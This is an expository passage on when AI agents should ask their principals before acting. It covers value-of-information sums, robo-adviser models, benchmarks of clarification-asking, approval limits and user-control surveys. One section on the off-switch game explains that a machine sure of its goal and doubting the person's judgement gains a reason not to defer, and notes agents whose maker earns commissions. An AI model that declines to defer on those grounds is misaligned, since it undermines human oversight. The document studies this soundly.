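
Irreversible steps can also justify a second question. One answer that is right 80% of the time is worthless here, but two such answers would save about $29. The agent would switch tickets only if both answers contradicted its guess, and with this rule it would buy the wrong ticket about 10% of the time. This works only if the errors in the two answers are unrelated. Repeating "Which ticket do you want?" may produce the same misunderstanding, so a better second question would be "When do you have to arrive?"

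Sometimes the agent can make the step reversible instead of asking. If a refundable fare costs $25 more, that is less than the $30 the agent would lose on average by relying on an answer that is right 90% of the time. But the traveller has to notice a mistake before the refund deadline.

The calculation also requires the agent to know how accurate its guesses are. An agent that is right 80% of the time but is 95% confident would see no value in a 90% accurate answer. It would buy the ticket without asking and lose $60 on average.

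### A robo-adviser that can ask or act

In the ticket example, the agent faces one decision. A robo-adviser decides again and again, so an answer it gets today can improve many later decisions. Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019), in *Robo-advising*, model an adviser that can either choose the client's portfolio each month or ask the client to choose. It tries to maximise the sum of the following score over all months:

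expected return − risk aversion × variance − cost of asking, if it asks

The client's risk aversion may differ between calm, normal and volatile markets, and the adviser starts without knowing it. When asked, the client picks the portfolio that fits their risk aversion plus a random error. The adviser infers the client's risk aversion from each choice and averages the results. It asks a fixed number of times in each kind of market, then decides alone whenever that kind of market returns.

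Alsabah and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of questions the adviser needs:

questions needed ≤ 1 + 4 × variance of the client's errors / (chance of failure × step²)

The step is the smallest difference in risk aversion that the adviser tries to detect. In the simulations, true risk aversion lies between 2.2 and 8.3, the client's errors can be up to 3 points either way, and the step is 0.1. For a 95% chance of finding the exact value, the formula gives a limit of about 25,000 questions in each kind of market. Yet with five questions, the simulated adviser did almost as well within about two years as one that knew the client's risk aversion from the start. The limit covers the worst case, and the adviser doesn't need the exact value, because a slightly wrong portfolio costs the client very little.

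They set the cost of asking at 0.08% of the portfolio, which is an hour of the client's time ($29.51) divided by an average account of $37,500. For Anna's $200,000 account, the same hour is about 0.015%, so her adviser can justify asking more questions.

The simulated adviser also did better than clients who chose for themselves every month, even when choosing cost them nothing, because it averaged out their errors. This depends on three assumptions that earlier sections give reason to doubt:

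- **Clients are right on average.** If the order of the options pushes Anna towards bold portfolios, averaging her choices won't remove the push. Alsabah and colleagues say that their analysis extends to clients who always err in one direction, but the adviser would have to know the size of the error to remove it.
- **Choices differ only because of attitude to risk.** If David picks a cautious portfolio because he expects stocks to fall, the adviser will conclude that he has become more averse to risk.
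- **Attitudes never change within one kind of market.** Once the adviser has its five answers for calm markets, it never asks about calm markets again, even 20 years later.

### A picture of the client that goes out of date

Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, let the client's attitude change. At each date, their adviser chooses investments to maximise:

expected return − (risk aversion / 2) × variance of the return

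Both terms cover the time left in the plan, and the adviser updates its estimate of the client's risk aversion as it goes. Risk aversion changes with age, with the economy and occasionally for personal reasons. The adviser can track age and the economy on its own, but it learns about personal changes only when it contacts the client, so its estimate is more likely to be out of date the longer it waits.

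Frequent contact also has a drawback, so there is a best interval between contacts. Clients overstate their tolerance for risk just after stocks rise and understate it just after stocks fall. Over a longer gap, good and bad months partly cancel out, so the answer depends less on the client's current mood.

Capponi and colleagues give an approximate formula for the average error in the adviser's estimate of the client's risk tolerance. The table shows its results for illustrative values from their paper: 20% volatility, a 5% chance each month of a large personal change, and a client who reacts fairly strongly to recent returns.

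| Months between contacts | Average error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 6 | 13% |
| 12 | 18% |

With these values, contact every four months is best, and monthly contact is about as bad as yearly contact. The best interval is longer for clients who react more strongly to the market and shorter for those whose lives change more often. Some firms already discourage frequent changes to risk scores. Capponi and colleagues quote a policy from the robo-adviser Wealthfront that allowed clients one change a month and encouraged anyone who attempted more than three in a year to find another manager.

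However, the adviser in this model can see the market returns that cause the bias. If it knew how strongly the client reacts to them, it could subtract the effect and ask as often as it liked. Capponi and colleagues suggest that the bias can also represent clients who override the adviser's portfolio, in which case correcting for it wouldn't help.

The model also treats the client's calm attitude as the true one and the reaction to the market as a mistake. That is reasonable for someone who feels bold after a good month, but more doubtful for David, who learned in a crash how it feels to lose $105,000.

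### Why an uncertain machine has reason to defer

Both robo-advisers use questions to estimate how much risk a client will take. In 2016, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a model, now known as an assistance game, that covers goals of any kind. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the person knows. The machine tries to maximise the total reward it expects, averaged over all the goals it treats as possible. It can therefore earn more reward by learning about the goal from what the person says and does.

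In later work, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simplified game to show why such a machine might also let a person switch it off. The machine is considering an action whose value to the person, *U*, it doesn't know. It can act, do nothing, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person knows *U* and approves only actions with a positive value, the three options are worth:

- acting: the average of *U*
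- doing nothing: 0
- deferring: the average of *U*, with every negative value replaced by 0

Deferring is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*. Suppose a purchase has an 80% chance of being worth $100 to the principal and a 20% chance of costing them $300. Acting is worth 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $300, or $20 on average. Deferring is worth 0.8 × $100, or $80, because the principal would block the purchase if it were bad.

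People make mistakes, so the real benefit of deferring to them is smaller. If the principal makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, deferring is worth $66. If the machine is certain that the purchase is good, it expects $100 from acting and only $90 from deferring, because the principal would wrongly block one good purchase in ten. A machine that is sure of the goal and doubts the principal's judgement therefore has a reason not to ask.

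The machine may also become very sure of the wrong goal. If it considers only price and airline when it learns about a traveller, no amount of evidence will lead it to infer a dislike of layovers. The model also assumes that the person knows the goal. If Carla has no settled view about how much risk to take, she can't supply the missing value of *U*. Finally, the model assumes that the person and the machine have the same goal, which may not be true of an agent whose maker earns a commission on each sale.

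### Whether language models ask

Language models may not consider whether asking a question would help before they answer. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave four models planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, and withheld some of the user's goals. The models could see the plan the user had in mind, which contained clues to the missing goals. None of them asked a question. With the better of two prompts, Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest of the models that finished most of the puzzles, got the full list of goals right in 12% to 52% of cases, depending on the type of puzzle.

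This is weak evidence that models won't ask, because the prompts required them to name all the goals in a single answer. When Sikes and Sreedharan instead told models to ask questions, and had another model answer as the user, performance improved greatly on some types of puzzle.

A model told to ask when necessary may still ask at the wrong times. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tested this in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* using questions about financial tables. An ambiguous question might refer to "the operating loss" when the table gives separate figures for 2018 and 2019. When the prompt let it choose between asking and answering, Qwen2.5-7B asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones, which is worse than choosing at random.

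Li and colleagues then trained the model with a method they call CIGAsk, which rewards it for three things. The first is a correct final answer. The second is asking when a question is ambiguous, with a penalty for staying silent then or for asking about a clear question. The third is information gain, which measures how much the user's reply helps:

information gain = log(probability of the right answer with the reply) − log(probability without it)

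A fixed copy of the model supplies the probabilities. If the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 50% to 90%, the gain is log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59.

After training, the model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Its answers scored 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 for a version that had only learned from examples and never asked. But only 16% of the benchmark's questions are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about three in five of its requests would be unnecessary.

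Information gain also differs from the value of asking, because it does not measure how serious a mistake would be. A reply that settles whether a traveller wants an aisle seat can provide as much information as one that settles which city they are flying to. An agent trained only to maximize information gain would then have no reason to ask about the city first.

### When more questions stop helping

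Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, applied a similar reward to agents that carry out tasks, such as changing an order or a flight. They trained a small model to monitor the agent and decide when to ask the user a question. They tested it with five agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks with vague instructions. Average success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and average success was 23.0%, slightly lower than with no questions.

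How well a question was written was a poor guide to how useful it was. When Deng and colleagues rewarded an agent for asking questions that another model judged to be well written, its success rate on the airline tasks fell to 8%, from 14% with no questions.

They also varied how many questions the small model could ask. One agent's success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to more than 21% with a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell as the limit increased further. They suggest that the extra exchanges distracted the agent. Better questions could not have prevented most of this agent's failures, because it completed only 18% of tasks even when the instructions fully described the user's goal.

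The pattern was similar in software. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) took reports of real software problems, removed some of the details, and had an agent try to fix the problems. Before it started, another model could ask the user questions. The researchers trained one such model, CLARITI, to ask about details that affect success and that a user is likely to know. These are the results for 250 problems:

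| Who asked the questions | Problems fixed | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI beat GPT-5 by three problems out of 250, which could easily be chance, but it asked 41% fewer questions. CLARITI closed three-quarters of the performance gap between the incomplete and the full reports.

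As the number of questions grew, success levelled off and a smaller share of the questions had an answer in the full report. Even for CLARITI and GPT-5, the full report could answer only about 37% of the questions. The answerable ones tended to be about things a user can see or do. Most people can copy an error message into a reply, but few can describe a program's internal state. Similarly, a traveller can probably say more accurately when they have to arrive than how much an hour of waiting is worth to them.

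In all four experiments, a language model with access to the user's real goal or the full report played the user. A simulated user like this knows what it wants and doesn't get tired of questions. The scripted test of investment advice had the same limitation, because its clients always gave a clear reply. The calculation at the start of this section implies that a question that looks valuable when the answer is nearly perfect may be worth little when a real person answers. The experiments show that models can learn to ask better questions, but probably overstate how much real users would gain.

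### Setting a limit on what an agent may do alone

A principal can also decide in advance which actions need approval. The value of asking suggests where to draw the line. Approval is worthwhile when the loss it prevents is greater than the cost of the interruption, which gives a limit on how costly a possible mistake can be before the agent has to ask:

limit = cost of asking / (chance of a mistake × share of mistakes the person would catch)

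At $29.51 an hour, a minute of Anna's time costs about $0.50. If her agent gets 5% of purchases wrong and she would catch every mistake, it should ask whenever a mistake could cost more than about $10. If it gets 1% wrong, the limit rises to about $50.

The limit also rises if Anna catches fewer mistakes, because asking her then prevents fewer of them. If she approves everything without reading it, asking her achieves nothing, and she needs another form of protection, such as refundable purchases or a lower cap on total spending.

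A spending limit treats a purchase's price as a measure of the harm it could do, but the two can differ greatly. A $300 ticket with free cancellation may carry little risk, while a $5 monthly subscription costs $600 over ten years. Cancelling a lease costs nothing at the time. So an agent needs a separate rule for irreversible steps, whatever their price, and a cap on total spending as well as on each purchase. In Project Deal, a budget didn't stop one agent from buying its owner a second snowboard.

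A question can be worth asking before repeated purchases even if it isn't before a single one. Asking Anna which coffee she likes may not be worth a minute of her time for one $5 bag, but it probably is for a year of weekly orders.

### How much control people want to keep

People want different limits on AI for different tasks. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey of 45 tasks, respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 25% of answers about communication, 21% of those about travel and 17% of those about personal finance. In another 19% of the personal finance answers, they wanted the AI to do none of it. A single default for financial agents could not suit both groups.

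One respondent would let the AI coordinate an appointment but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Respondents explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the 2,156 written answers that the researchers could classify. The researchers asked how the AI should do the task and didn't mention approval, so people who left it out may have taken it for granted or not thought about it. An agent shouldn't treat that omission as permission to act without approval.

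Keeping control can have a price. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, and tried to increase the value of their own collection. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model:

- an adviser, which recommended a move that the player could change or reject
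- a coach, which commented on the move the player had planned
- a delegate, which made the move without letting the player change it

Players could also ignore the AI on any turn and make the move themselves. Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the adviser for another game, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. Yet groups seemed to do best with the delegate. They captured about 8 percentage points more of the maximum possible gain than groups in an earlier study who had played without AI, compared with 3 points more with the coach and 1 with the adviser. The delegate's advantage is only suggestive, because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for making three comparisons (p = 0.10).

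Zhu and colleagues think that players filtered out some of the AI adviser's better offers. Players changed 29% of the proposals they requested from it, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Time pressure may have contributed, since each turn lasted 60 seconds and the adviser took more than 10 seconds to respond.

The game also removed the main reason to keep a person involved, which is to find out what they want, because the experimenters fixed what each chip was worth. A player who changed a good offer usually just lost points. When an agent proposes a travel booking, however, it may learn something new from the traveller's changes, such as that they can't stand layovers. The result is therefore most relevant to tasks where the goal is clear and the AI pursues it better than the person does.

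Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise, which they did not test. The agent would announce each action, wait for a fixed time, and go ahead unless the user objected. If the user isn't paying attention, the purchase goes through, whereas an agent that needs approval would do nothing. Requiring approval is safer for a non-refundable ticket, unless the fare is about to rise. A waiting period makes more sense for groceries, where a missed delivery may be worse than the wrong brand of rice.

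### When to check an old instruction

Permission to act can also go out of date. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that something in Anna's life makes her instruction wrong, as in the robo-adviser example above. The instruction then has an 81% chance of still being right after four months and a 54% chance after a year. Asking becomes more valuable as the agent's confidence falls. If the agent is choosing between two options and Anna's answers are right 90% of the time, asking her would lower the chance of a mistake by 9 percentage points after four months and by 36 after a year.

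A fixed review date makes sense when the agent can't see what has changed. If it can, it should ask sooner. A new job, a move to another city or a birth in the family could suddenly make an old instruction wrong, and an agent with access to Anna's calendar or email might notice. But Anna would have to share more personal information, and some of what the agent notices will be irrelevant.

A market crash is a harder case. It may change how much a client can afford to lose, so the agent has a reason to get in touch at once, but fear also affects answers most during a crash. The agent could ask immediately about facts, such as whether David has lost his job or needs the money sooner, and wait a few weeks before asking how much risk he wants to take.

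The agent also needs to know what to do if nobody replies to a review. It can stop acting on an instruction to buy concert tickets, but stopping Carla's pension contributions or Anna's rent payments could do more harm than continuing them. The principal should therefore choose the default for each instruction when they first give it.
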